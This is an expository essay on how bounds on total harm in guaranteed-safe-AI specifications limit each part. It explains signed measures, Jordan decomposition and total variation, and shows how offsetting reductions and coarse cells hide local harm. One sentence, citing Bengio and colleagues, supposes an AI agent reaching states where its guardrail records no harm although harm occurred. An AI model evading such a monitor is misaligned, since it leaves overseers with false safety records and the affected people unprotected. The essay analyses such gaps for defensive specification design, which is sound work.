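# When a Bound on Total Harm Bounds Every Part, and How Cancellation Breaks It

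## Harm totals in a safety specification

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. It can limit a total, such as the number of injuries in a city over a year. A limit on a total also limits each entry in the sum, provided that no entry can be negative. If some entries can be negative, an improvement in one place may offset a large harm in another and keep the total within the limit. The same arithmetic comes up in pollution markets, in studies of medical treatments and in the training of AI systems under constraints.

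### Guaranteed safe AI

The question matters for a proposal that would require the developer of a powerful AI system to give a quantitative guarantee about the system's effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that developers now rely mostly on tests, which can find failures but reveal little about untried inputs when they find none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures supports only a conditional conclusion. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as driving conditions stay the same. The estimate may no longer hold if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

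Dalrymple and colleagues want three components in addition to tests. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In one of their examples, a system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would require the system to refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen. The verifier would establish for each order that the risk stays below a conservative limit.

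Let π be a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because a single distribution would often be too precise. Nobody can predict human behaviour with precise odds, for instance, so the model may include a range of ways people might act, and the verifier must check the specification against each. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

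Dalrymple and colleagues restrict scores to numbers between 0 and 1 because they want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising. A sum of harms has no natural maximum, so it cannot serve directly as a specification, but the probability that it exceeds a limit can be used in one. If H is the total harm and B is the limit, the specification may require that the probability of H exceeding B be at most, say, one in a million under every distribution that the model allows. The randomness doesn't change the arithmetic of totals and parts, which applies within any single outcome where H ≤ B.

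Any such guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how errors in the model weaken it. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

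One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI system could reliably carry out elaborate and dangerous plans, that would be evidence that accurate models are possible. This last reply seems weaker than the others, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, and the proposal needs one that people can audit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, describes verifiable world models as still challenging to construct.

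Dalrymple set out to put the approach into practice as the first director of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme is backed by £59m, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In November 2025, the agency dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems, because general models had improved faster than expected, and put its effort into software tools for modelling and proof (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, judges early international consensus on verified "gatekeepers" for AI less likely than before. The thesis gives cybersecurity as the first field of application and the end of 2027 as the closing date.

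The programme's change of direction makes harm totals less pressing in the short run, because a proof that a firewall has no exploitable bug doesn't involve summing harms over a population. A safety proof for an electricity grid or supply chain controller probably does, and Ammann still lists both as later applications.

### Why the specification is likely to bound a total

The definition doesn't require harms to be added up. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to consist of many separate inequalities, and for self-driving cars they suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. Still, there are practical reasons to expect specifications to use totals.

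Any model that a verifier can handle is coarse, because the real world has uncountably many states and a proof that went through them one at a time would never finish. In the comments under *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, a 2023 post, Dalrymple agreed with a critic that formal verification of real systems depends on coarse-graining, in which the modeller merges the uncountable states into a finite number of classes. He also accepted that computing time trades off against the tightness of the resulting bound. But he argued that a bound from a coarse model can still be sound, and that if it is too loose to justify confidence in a policy, nobody deploys the policy.

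A *cell* is the smallest region that a world model distinguishes. If the model has one figure for air pollution in a district, the district is a cell, and the model does not represent differences between its streets. The harm figure for a cell is therefore a total over everything inside it. Smaller cells would separate more of these harms, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make a specification easier to write and verify, though the predictions may become less accurate. They also require the model to be detailed enough to express the specification, so a separate guarantee for each resident requires a model that distinguishes the residents.

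The other reason is that nobody can list every local harm in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the recipient and their situation, and people disagree about the edge cases. A list of forbidden outcomes covers only what its drafters thought of, whereas a count of injuries includes every injury, however it came about, provided that the world model contains the route that led to it. Dalrymple and colleagues make this condition part of their definition: the model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

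Dalrymple's earlier plans tend to favour broad limits of this sort. The 2023 post recommends specifying the absence of a catastrophe, on the grounds that human values as a whole are too hard to write down. Safety regulation in other industries takes a similar approach. The 2024 paper describes a "societal risk curve", which sets how many adverse events of a given size society will accept in a year, regardless of who suffers them.

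Adding up harm has a known problem even without negative terms. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) treat the sum of expected harm over all individuals as the "obvious" measure of harm to a society, and show that it can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. The 2024 paper, which Halpern wrote with sixteen others, cites *Quantifying Harm* among the candidates for a formal account of harm.

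Suppose that the total harm H is the sum of n local harms, H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, and that the verifier has proved H ≤ B. If none of the local harms is negative, then hᵢ ≤ B for every i, so the harm to any district or person, or in any month, is within the limit for the whole. A single proof then protects even places that the drafters never named. But if one local harm is negative, another can exceed B while the total stays within it.

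### Parts, local terms and baselines

A *part* is one of the pieces over which the sum runs, such as a region, a group, a single person, a causal path (one of the routes by which an action has its effect) or a period of time. A *decomposition* writes the total as a sum with one number for each part, and that number is the part's *local term*. One total has many decompositions. A hospital can break down the same hundred infections by ward, by month or by the patient's age, and a bound that protects every ward does not limit the harm in each month unless the monthly terms meet the same conditions. If the parts are regions, each must consist of one or more whole cells, because the model has no figure for anything smaller.

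Many harm totals measure change from a *baseline* state or action, which in this literature is usually inaction. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original programme thesis, gives as a sample specification an upper bound on the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have escaped harm had the system done nothing. Ammann (2026) similarly bounds the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This wording is looser, because it could also mean the difference between two overall probabilities, regardless of whether the same person is harmed in both cases. The 2023 post instead uses as its baseline a course of events in which no powerful AI system takes any action. For a single controller in a world full of other AI systems, the two kinds of inaction could give quite different numbers.

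Subtracting a baseline is also the most common way for negative terms to enter a sum that had none. An early version of the plan is an example. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in 2022 under the online name davidad, supposes that people could find a set of features of the world's future course, none of which can rise above zero, such that keeping all of them near zero would make human survival likely. These features all have the same sign, so none can offset another. But a footnote adds that, for an initial period, the plan would score only the effect of the system's own actions on those features. That effect is a difference between two values, so it can be positive or negative.

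Let bᵢ be the harm in part i under the baseline and xᵢ the harm after the action. If harm is something like a count of injuries, neither can be negative, but the change dᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ can be. *Net harm* is the sum of the changes with their signs, d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, so reductions in one part offset increases in another. *Gross harm* is the sum of the increases alone, so each part contributes dᵢ if dᵢ is positive and zero otherwise.

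### The four districts

For example, a city has four districts, each of which starts with 10 units of harm. A unit might be one hospital admission a month, or any other measure that means the same thing in every district. After an AI system takes an action, the figures are as follows.

| District | Harm before | Harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| B | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| C | 10 | 11 | +1 |
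| D | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| City | 40 | 41 | +1 |

Taking the starting state as the baseline means assuming that every district would have stayed at 10 without the action. Each district is both a part and a cell. The level of harm after the action decomposes into 18 + 3 + 11 + 9 = 41, and the change from the baseline decomposes into 8 − 7 + 1 − 1 = 1. Net harm is 1 and gross harm is 9. The action satisfies both a specification that caps the city's total harm at 41 and one that caps its net harm at 1.

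## Why a bound on a nonnegative sum bounds every part

After the action, harm in the four districts totals 41. No district can have less than zero harm, so none can have more than 41. The same reasoning works for any number of parts. It uses four premises, some of which can be weaker than stated here.

### The premises and the proof

Suppose that someone wants to protect part k, which might be district A or a particular resident. The premises are:

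1. The total is the sum of the local terms: H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.
2. No local term is negative: hᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.
3. Part k is one of the parts in the sum.
4. The total is within the limit: H ≤ B.

Let R be the sum of all the terms except hₖ. Since H is a sum (premise 1) and hₖ is in it (premise 3), hₖ = H − R. Since no term is negative (premise 2), R is at least zero, and subtracting it cannot give more than H. Finally, H is at most B (premise 4). In one line:

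hₖ = H − R ≤ H ≤ B.

The proof also covers groups of parts. Districts A and C together cannot have more harm than the bound B, because the remaining districts cannot have less than zero. The bound also limits how many parts can be badly affected. If m parts each have at least t units of harm, they have at least m × t together, so m is at most B/t. Under a limit of 45 units, no more than two of the four districts can reach 18 units.

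Premise 2 is stronger than the proof needs. Only R has to be at least zero, and hₖ can have either sign. A higher lower bound on R gives a tighter bound on hₖ. For example, if every district has at least 3 units of unavoidable harm, the other three districts have at least 9 between them, so a limit of 45 on the city limits each district to 36. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) similarly combines a limit on the expected cost that a controller accumulates over time with a lower bound on that accumulated cost to derive a limit on the immediate cost of any single state.

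When the parts are moments in time, a limit on the total bounds each part more tightly, by whatever earlier parts have left of the limit. This result comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of cost within a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to write such a limit, and one of its lemmas treats the limit as a budget. If the limit is 10 and the first three steps have costs of 4, 3 and 2, the remaining budget falls from 10 to 6, then 3, then 1. The total stays within the limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. The proof requires that costs are never negative, so that the budget never grows, and a footnote in the survey marks this assumption as important.

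The budget rule is stricter than the per-step limit hₖ ≤ B. If the only rule were that no step may cause more than 10 units of harm, three steps could cause 30. But Wachi and colleagues judge limits on single steps easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in experiments, which makes the per-step limit useful in practice.

### Regions, events and averages

A *measure* μ assigns each region a size of zero or more, so that the sizes of separate pieces add up, even if there are infinitely many pieces. Area is a measure, and so is the amount of harm in a region if harm is never negative. A region never has a larger measure than a region that contains it. The proof in the lecture notes *Measures* uses the same argument as the one about R. It splits the larger region C into the smaller region A and the remainder D. Then μ(C) = μ(A) + μ(D), which is at least μ(A) because μ(D) is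 at least zero.

Heil's *Abstract Measure Theory* (2011) calls this property monotonicity and warns that it can fail for measures that take negative values. Monotonicity implies that if a region has zero harm, so does every part of it that the measure assigns a value to. The measure assigns no value to a single street inside a cell of a world model. The cell's limit therefore extends to the street only if we assume that the cell's figure is a total of street-level harms and that none of those is negative.

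For probabilities, the whole is the event that at least one catastrophe on a list happens. This event happens whenever a particular catastrophe on the list does, so it is at least as likely as each of them. If its probability is at most ε, the probability of each catastrophe is also at most ε. This holds even if the catastrophes overlap or cause one another.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a method that fits this version. They represent harm as a single yes-or-no event and leave its definition open. Their system weighs many theories of the world by how plausible the data make them. For a proposed action, it looks for a cautious theory, the one that maximizes plausibility multiplied by the predicted chance of harm. They prove that, after enough independent observations, the chance of harm under this theory is at least as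 high as the true chance, provided that the true theory was among the candidates from the start. The proof does not give the number of observations needed. A guardrail could then block any action for which the cautious theory's chance of harm exceeds a threshold. If "harm" means that at least one listed catastrophe happens, the same threshold applies to the chance of each catastrophe on the list.

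Limiting the total by limiting each part requires a stricter limit on the parts than on the total. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one event happens is at most the sum of the separate chances. If each of 100 catastrophes has a chance of at most one in a million, the chance of at least one can be as high as one in 10,000. An engineer who can only check the events separately therefore has to divide the permitted risk among them. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) does this for controllers that plan ahead under uncertainty, requiring the shares to add up to no more than the overall limit. According to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), equal shares are the usual choice, and even the best division tends to be quite conservative in practice.

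The third version concerns averages over possible outcomes. The expected total is the sum of the expected local terms, so if E[H] ≤ B and no term can be negative, then E[hₖ] ≤ B. This does not limit how large hₖ can be in a single outcome, but Markov's inequality limits the probability of large values, with P(hₖ ≥ t) ≤ B/t for any t > 0. The inequality holds because outcomes in which hₖ is at least t contribute at least t × P(hₖ ≥ t) to the average, and the remaining outcomes cannot contribute less than zero. Unlike the earlier proof, this one requires hₖ itself to be nonnegative.

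This bound is often weak. If the expected harm to the city is at most 10, the chance that a district suffers 100 or more is at most 10%. For a harm of 10 or more, the formula gives 100%, which rules nothing out. The bound falls to one in a million only when t reaches ten million. The earlier type of specification, which limits the probability that H exceeds B, gives a much stronger guarantee because the same limit then applies to every part.

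Wachi and colleagues similarly contrast limits on expected cost with limits that must hold with probability 1. The second kind is stricter and usually makes the system safer, but tends to reduce its reward.

### Totals that are not sums

The argument works for any total H that is at least as large as each part, not only for a sum, because the last step uses only hₖ ≤ H. The largest of the local terms is one such total, and it is at most B exactly when every part is. *Event Constrained Programming* gives the counterpart for probabilities. Requiring many constraints to hold together with some probability is equivalent to a single requirement on the largest of the constraint functions, which avoids the loss that occurs when an engineer divides the risk among the constraints. However, a limit on the maximum does little to limit the overall amount of harm. With a maximum of 45, the four districts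 could have 180 units between them.

The bound also holds when parts overlap. A patient who moves from one ward to another may count in the figures for both, while the hospital counts that patient once. The hospital's total is then smaller than the sum of the ward figures, but at least as large as the figure for any one ward. Harms can also interact. For example, two pollutants together can do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The bound still holds as long as the total is no smaller than any part.

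Some combined figures are smaller than their parts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two redundant components, such as a car's camera and radar, which can both detect objects. If each has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a trip, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. But a proof that both fail on at most one trip in a million is consistent with a camera that fails on one trip in a thousand. The joint figure therefore doesn't give a one-in-a-million guarantee to someone whose safety depends on the camera alone.

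### Weights and omissions

A specification may give some harms more weight than others. If it requires w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ ≤ B, and no weight or harm is negative, then wₖhₖ ≤ B for every part. When wₖ is positive, this means hₖ ≤ B/wₖ, so a harm with a weight of one half can be as large as 2B.

An average is a total with small weights. In a city of a million people, each person's harm has a weight of one in a million, so a limit of 0.001 on average harm per person allows one person to suffer 1,000 units if nobody else suffers any. Expected harm works the same way, with probabilities as the weights. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, its harm can be up to 1,000 times the limit on expected harm. Markov's inequality is this calculation applied to all the outcomes with harm of at least t.

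Reinforcement learning often gives later costs less weight, usually by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a cost at step 100 has a weight of about 0.37, so its bound is about 2.7 times B. At step 500, the bound is about 150 times B. A system could therefore meet a limit on discounted cost and still do serious damage late in its run.

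In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) worked out how much discounting weakens this type of guarantee. They trained control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. One safety condition they consider is that the chance of entering any unsafe state during a run stays below a limit δ. Without discounting, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ is enough, because the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number.

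With discounting, their proof guarantees only a bound of κδ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps of the run. If γ is 0.99 and the steps run from 0 to 100, κ is about 1.7, so an intended limit of 1% becomes about 1.7%. κ is smaller than the last step's factor of 2.7 because it averages over the whole run, and earlier steps have smaller factors. Mestres and colleagues still chose to discount because discounting with a smoother cost function worked better in their experiments. They show that dividing the allowance by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

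A bound on H doesn't limit a part that has a weight of zero or that the sum leaves out. If a fifth district lies just outside the city boundary, its harm could be 10 or 10,000 without changing H. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all relevant effects, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because harm to the neighbours isn't relevant if the specification counts only harm to the city's residents. A total over one year also leaves out an illness that begins the year after, even if the exposure took place within the year.

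The AI system can also cause omissions. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that can reach unusual states in which the guardrail records no harm although harm has occurred. The recorded total then satisfies the limit but omits that harm. Drafters will not find this problem by checking their list of parts, because the missing term depends on what the agent does.

The last premise, H ≤ B, has to be true of the actual harm, but the verifier uses the world model's estimate. If the estimate is too high, the bound still holds, because the actual total is lower. If the estimate may be too low by up to e units, the bound on each part becomes B + e. It isn't safe to divide e among the parts, because the whole error can fall on one of them.

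### Concentration within the limit

Suppose that the city sets a cap of 45 on total harm. The action in the example passes, because its final levels add up to 41. So would very different distributions:

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final levels in the example | 18 | 3 | 11 | 9 | 41 |
| Even spread | 11.25 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 45 |
| All harm in one district | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

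The cap guarantees that district A has no more than 45 units, and the last row shows that no lower limit holds in general. If the other districts stay at their final levels, which total 23 units, A can have at most 22, but the cap does not require them to stay there. District A began with 10 units, so its harm could more than quadruple without breaching the cap if the other districts improved enough. This problem occurs in practice in pollution markets, which limit total pollution and let firms trade their shares of it.

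A single person may also bear the whole of B, so the bound can be useless for individuals. A limit of 1,000 injuries a year for a city implies that no resident suffers more than 1,000 a year, but nobody could plausibly suffer that many anyway. The bound is informative only when B is smaller than the harm that one part could plausibly suffer. If a death counts as one unit and the cap is half a unit, the cap rules out any death. For large populations and ordinary accidents, a cap that low would probably also rule out most useful activity.

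This is less of a problem for the probability version, because a limit of one in a million on the chance of any listed catastrophe is an equally strict limit on the chance of each one. The argument from total to part therefore seems most useful for rare disasters that nobody is willing to accept, and much less useful for common harms that a city tolerates in some number.

A bound on the amount of harm also does not limit its concentration. Ten units in a cell with an area of 1 have a density of 10 units per unit of area, while the same 10 units in a cell with an area of 0.01 have a density of 1,000. Both cells satisfy a cap of 10. The extreme case is the point measure, a standard example in *Measures*, which gives a size of 1 to every set that contains a chosen point and 0 to every other set. The amount in a region around the point remains 1 as the region shrinks, so the density grows without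 limit.

Whether density matters depends on the harm. For hospital admissions, the count may be all that matters. For a toxic gas measured in kilograms, the damage depends on the concentration people breathe, so an amount that is safe when spread over a whole district could be lethal in one street. A specification can limit the density in each cell by capping the amount at the permitted density times the cell's area. This cap controls only the average density over the cell, so the gas may still collect in one corner.

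A cap on the amount still limits the area that can have a high density. If the density is at least 1,000 throughout a region, the amount there is at least 1,000 times the region's area. Under a cap of 10, the region can therefore cover at most 0.01 units of area, though the density inside it may be far above 1,000.

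## Signed totals and what they conceal

Harm changes by +8, −7, +1 and −1 in the four districts, so the citywide change, H, is 1. District A's change is eight times that. The proof that a limit on the total limits every part fails at a single step, because R, the sum of the other districts' changes, can now be negative. For district A, R is −7 + 1 − 1 = −7, so its change, H − R, is 1 + 7 = 8. The other premises all hold, with the total limited to 1.

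The limit on the number of badly affected parts also fails when changes are signed. Harm could rise by 8 units in each of 1,000 districts and fall by 8 in each of 1,000 others, for a net change of zero. If nothing limits how far a part can fall, a limit on the total puts no limit on any part. For any number K, a change of K in one district and B − K in another gives a total of B.

### Signed measures

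A *signed measure* assigns each region a value, which may be negative. The lecture notes *Signed Measures* give three conditions. First, the empty region has the value zero. Second, if a region consists of separate pieces, even infinitely many, its value is the sum of theirs, and if that sum is finite, it must not depend on the order of the pieces. Third, the measure may take the value +∞ or −∞ but not both, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Real harm totals are finite, so the third condition rarely matters here.

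Subtracting one finite measure from another always gives a signed measure, so the change in harm from a baseline is one.

Signed measures are not monotone, so a region can have a smaller value than one of its parts. The notes prove only that if a region's value is finite, so is the value of each part, which gives no usable bound. In the notes, a region is *null* only if every sub-region has measure zero, not just the region as a whole. Districts C and D together have measure zero but are not null, because harm rose by 1 in C and fell by 1 in D. A net figure of zero can therefore result from either no change or large changes that offset each other.

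### Separating the increases from the reductions

By the Hahn decomposition theorem, any signed measure μ splits the space into two regions, P and N, where no part of P has a negative value and no part of N has a positive one. In the city, P is districts A and C, and N is districts B and D. If there are finitely many cells, sorting them by sign gives P and N. If μ has a density, P is the set of points where the density is at least zero.

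The Jordan decomposition uses this split to write μ as the difference of two ordinary measures. For any region E,

μ⁺(E) = μ(E ∩ P) and μ⁻(E) = −μ(E ∩ N),

where E ∩ P is the portion of E that lies in P. Neither can be negative, and μ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. For the whole city, this gives 1 = 9 − 8. The 9 is the city's gross harm, and the 8 is the sum of the reductions. Because μ⁺ is an ordinary measure, the argument from total to part works for it without change. If μ⁺ of the city is at most 9, the increase in every district, and in every group of districts, is at most 9.

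A district with no change could go into either P or N, so the Hahn decomposition is not quite unique. Fischer (2012), in *Existence, uniqueness, and minimality of the Jordan measure decomposition*, proves that this choice does not affect μ⁺ or μ⁻. He also proves that the Jordan decomposition is minimal, meaning that whenever μ is the difference of two nonnegative measures, the first is at least as large as μ⁺ and the second is at least as large as μ⁻.

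For example, the city's net harm is also 41 − 40, the total level of harm after the action minus the total before. Both figures are 32 higher than in 9 − 8 because they include harm that was present before and after: 10 units in A, 3 in B, 10 in C and 9 in D. However the same district figures are divided into harms and offsets, the harms total at least 9.

### Total variation

The *total variation* of μ is the sum of its positive and negative parts, both counted as positive. In the city it is 9 + 8 = 17. An equivalent definition doesn't mention P and N. Divide the space into pieces A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, add up the sizes of their values without their signs, and take the largest result that any division can give:

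|μ|(X) = the largest value of |μ(A₁)| + |μ(A₂)| + … + |μ(Aₙ)|,

where X is the whole space.

The course notes *Total Variation of Finite Signed Measures* prove that the definitions agree. Each piece Aᵢ has value μ⁺(Aᵢ) − μ⁻(Aᵢ), whose absolute value is at most μ⁺(Aᵢ) + μ⁻(Aᵢ). The absolute values of all the pieces therefore sum to at most μ⁺(X) + μ⁻(X). Dividing X into P and N reaches that maximum, because the two pieces contribute μ⁺(X) and μ⁻(X). For the city, taking the whole as a single piece gives 1, while dividing it into P and N gives 9 + 8 = 17.

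Total variation is zero only if every region has the value zero, whereas a net figure of zero can also result from cancellation. But total variation counts improvements the same way as harms. An action that lowered harm by 17 units in one district and changed nothing else would also have a total variation of 17. Gross harm is half the sum of the total variation and the net figure. With a total variation of 17 and a net figure of 1, it is (17 + 1)/2 = 9.

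### The bound that survives when reductions are limited

A weaker guarantee remains if the other terms can fall only so far. Suppose that hⱼ is at least −mⱼ for every part j other than i, where each mⱼ is zero or more, and let M be the sum of these mⱼ. Then R is at least −M, and

hᵢ = H − R ≤ B + M.

No smaller bound holds in general, because if every other term is at its floor and hᵢ equals B + M, the total is exactly B.

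Many small negative values can together offset a large harm in one part. If the total is limited to 10 and each of 1,000 parts can fall as low as −0.1, one part can reach 109.9, about eleven times the limit, because the other 999 can lower the total by 99.9. With a million such parts, one part can reach 100,009.9. To keep every part to at most 20 when there are 1,000 parts, no floor could be lower than about −0.01.

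When the terms are changes from a baseline, the baseline often sets the floors. A district with 10 cases of an illness can have at most 10 fewer, so mⱼ is the baseline harm bⱼ. Under a net limit of 1, harm in district A can rise by at most 1 + 30 = 31 units, from 10 to 41, because harm in the other districts can fall by at most 30. Net harm is the city's total harm after the action minus the baseline total of 40, so capping the total at 41 is the same requirement and gives A the same protection.

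The allowance M therefore grows with the harm that already exists. If a city starts with 10,000 units of harm spread over many districts, a limit of 1 on the net increase still allows an increase of nearly 10,000 in one district. This limit protects a district no better than a cap of 10,001 on total harm. Benefits such as income have no comparable maximum, so counting them as negative harm can remove the floor.

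Markov's inequality has a similar extension to averages. If a district's change h is never below −m and its expected value is at most B, then h + m is never negative, and applying the inequality to h + m gives

P(h ≥ t) ≤ (B + m)/(t + m)

for any t above −m. With an expected harm of at most 10, the bound on the chance of 100 or more rises from 10% to 60/150, or 40%, if the harm can fall to −50. This too can be attained: a 40% chance of +100 and a 60% chance of −50 average exactly 10.

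### A net limit on every sub-region

A specification could apply the same net limit to every sub-region as well as to the city, where a sub-region is any set of cells, adjacent or not. This is equivalent to a limit on gross harm:

μ(E) ≤ B for every region E if and only if μ⁺(X) ≤ B.

To prove it, suppose first that μ⁺(X) ≤ B. For any region E,

μ(E) = μ⁺(E) − μ⁻(E) ≤ μ⁺(E) ≤ μ⁺(X) ≤ B.

Conversely, if the net limit holds for every region, it holds for P, so it also bounds μ⁺(X), which equals μ(P). Fischer proves the more general formula that μ⁺(A) is the largest net value of any sub-region of A. With a finite number of cells, μ⁺(X) is the sum of the positive terms.

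The equivalence depends on including every union of cells. In the city, the union with the highest net harm is A with C, at 9. A limit of 8 on each separate district would not rule it out. If the districts lie along a road in the order A, B, C, D, a limit of 8 on every unbroken stretch of road would not rule it out either, because the worst stretch is A alone. The union that matters consists of exactly the districts where harm rose. Drafters usually cannot know in advance which those will be, so if they list groups by postcode, age or income, they will include that union only by luck.

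A thousand cells have about 10³⁰¹ possible unions, far too many to check one by one. The equivalence replaces all those checks with a single sum of positive parts.

When effects are random, the union has to be chosen after the outcome is known. Suppose a coin toss decides whether harm rises by 10 in A and falls by 10 in B, or the reverse. Every union fixed before the toss has expected net harm of zero, but gross harm is 10 whichever way the coin lands. A limit on expected net harm for every fixed region is therefore much weaker than a limit on expected gross harm.

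Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that released data reveal little about any one person, already uses a bound over all subsets. In the local version, a mechanism randomises each person's data before release. Take two possible inputs, and let P and Q now stand for the probability distributions of the output that each would produce. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-private if, for every such pair of inputs and every set S of outputs,

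P(S) − γQ(S) ≤ δ, where γ = e^ε.

The left side is a signed measure of S, and its largest value over all sets is called the hockey-stick divergence. Nuradha, George and Hirche explain in *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) that, with finitely many outputs, this divergence equals the sum of the positive parts of P(x) − γQ(x) over all outputs x. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the corresponding criterion for neighbouring datasets and requires it to hold in both orders, because exchanging P and Q can change the result.

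For example, suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question, and a device reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. Let P be the distribution of the device's output for someone whose true answer is yes, Q the distribution for someone whose true answer is no, and γ = 2. The output "yes" contributes 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and "no" contributes 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −1.25. The positive parts sum to 0.25, so 0.25 is the smallest δ for which the device satisfies the definition.

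A limit on the signed total would be useless here. Both distributions sum to 1, so for every mechanism the signed total over all outputs is 1 − γ, which is never positive. This includes a mechanism that publishes each person's answer unchanged, even though the sum of its positive parts is 1, the highest possible value.

### How merging cells lowers gross harm

Gross harm depends on the size of the cells. Suppose that a modeller merges two cells with changes a and b into one cell with the change a + b. The positive part of the new cell cannot exceed the sum of the old ones:

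(a + b)⁺ ≤ a⁺ + b⁺.

Merging a and b into a single entry cannot increase gross harm, because neither a + b nor zero can be larger than a⁺ + b⁺. If a and b have the same sign, merging leaves gross harm unchanged. If one is positive and the other negative, gross harm falls by the smaller of |a| and |b|.

The loss depends on which cells the modeller merges. In the city, net harm is 1 in every row of this table, but gross harm is not:

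| Cells | Changes | Gross harm | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate districts | +8, −7, +1, −1 | 9 | 17 |
| A with C, B with D | +9, −8 | 9 | 17 |
| A with D, B with C | +7, −6 | 7 | 13 |
| A with B, C with D | +1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the modeller merges A with B and C with D, gross harm falls from 9 to 1, the same as net harm. A limit of 1 on gross harm would then allow the action, even though harm in A rose by 8.

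*Total Variation of Finite Signed Measures* proves in general that merging cells cannot increase total variation. Every division of the merged cells is also a division of the original space, so the maximum over divisions cannot be higher after merging. Gross harm is half the sum of total variation and net harm. Merging leaves net harm unchanged, so gross harm cannot rise either.

Coarse models do not have this disadvantage when all the terms are nonnegative, because a limit on a cell's total then also limits each of its parts. A limit on a cell's net change in harm does not limit the increases within the cell, so a verifier could prove that the positive changes of coarse cells sum to at most B even though true gross harm exceeds B. A sound proof would need a separate upper bound on the increases within each cell.

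In differential privacy, the same inequality is an advantage. Nuradha and colleagues use the data-processing inequality, a standard result that no processing of the outputs, including merging them, can raise the hockey-stick divergence. Once a mechanism meets the definition, nobody can weaken the guarantee by analysing the released data further. For harm, the inequality is a drawback, because a city that publishes only coarse figures can make gross harm look smaller but never larger.

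### Measured losses in land use

Land-use researchers have measured how much change is hidden when small areas are merged into larger ones. When farmers abandon one field and clear the forest next to it, a large cell containing both may show no change in forest area. Fuchs, Herold and colleagues (2015), in *Net change versus gross change in historic land use reconstructions*, examined Europe from 1900 to 2010 and warned that counting only net changes seriously underestimates how much land changes use.

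Fuchs, Prestele and Verburg (2018), in *A global assessment of gross and net land change dynamics*, extended the comparison to the whole world. They used 13 remote sensing datasets with resolutions of 30 to 100 metres and added up the changes within half-degree cells, which are about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. Earth system models, which simulate the climate together with land and oceans, commonly use cells of this size. The paper defines gross change as gains plus losses, so it corresponds to total variation rather than gross harm.

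Total variation within these cells was much larger than net change in all parts of the world. Earlier global datasets were based on the assumption that such offsetting changes occur only where farmers in the tropics regularly move between plots. For cropland, total variation ranged from 116% to 285% of net change, depending on the landscape type. At 285%, each hectare of net change comes from about 1.9 hectares of change in one direction and 0.9 in the other. Settlements had lower ratios, between 113% and 143%, because built-up land seldom changes to another use. In a scenario for 2000 to 2040, counting gains and losses separately gave about 50% more land change worldwide than counting only net change.

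Some of this difference may be measurement error. If a map mislabels a patch of forest as cropland one year and labels it correctly the next, the comparison records a change that never happened. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that maps of change are usually less accurate than maps of a single year. For one global dataset they used, other researchers had found accuracies of only 61% in Dar es Salaam and 54% in Kathmandu.

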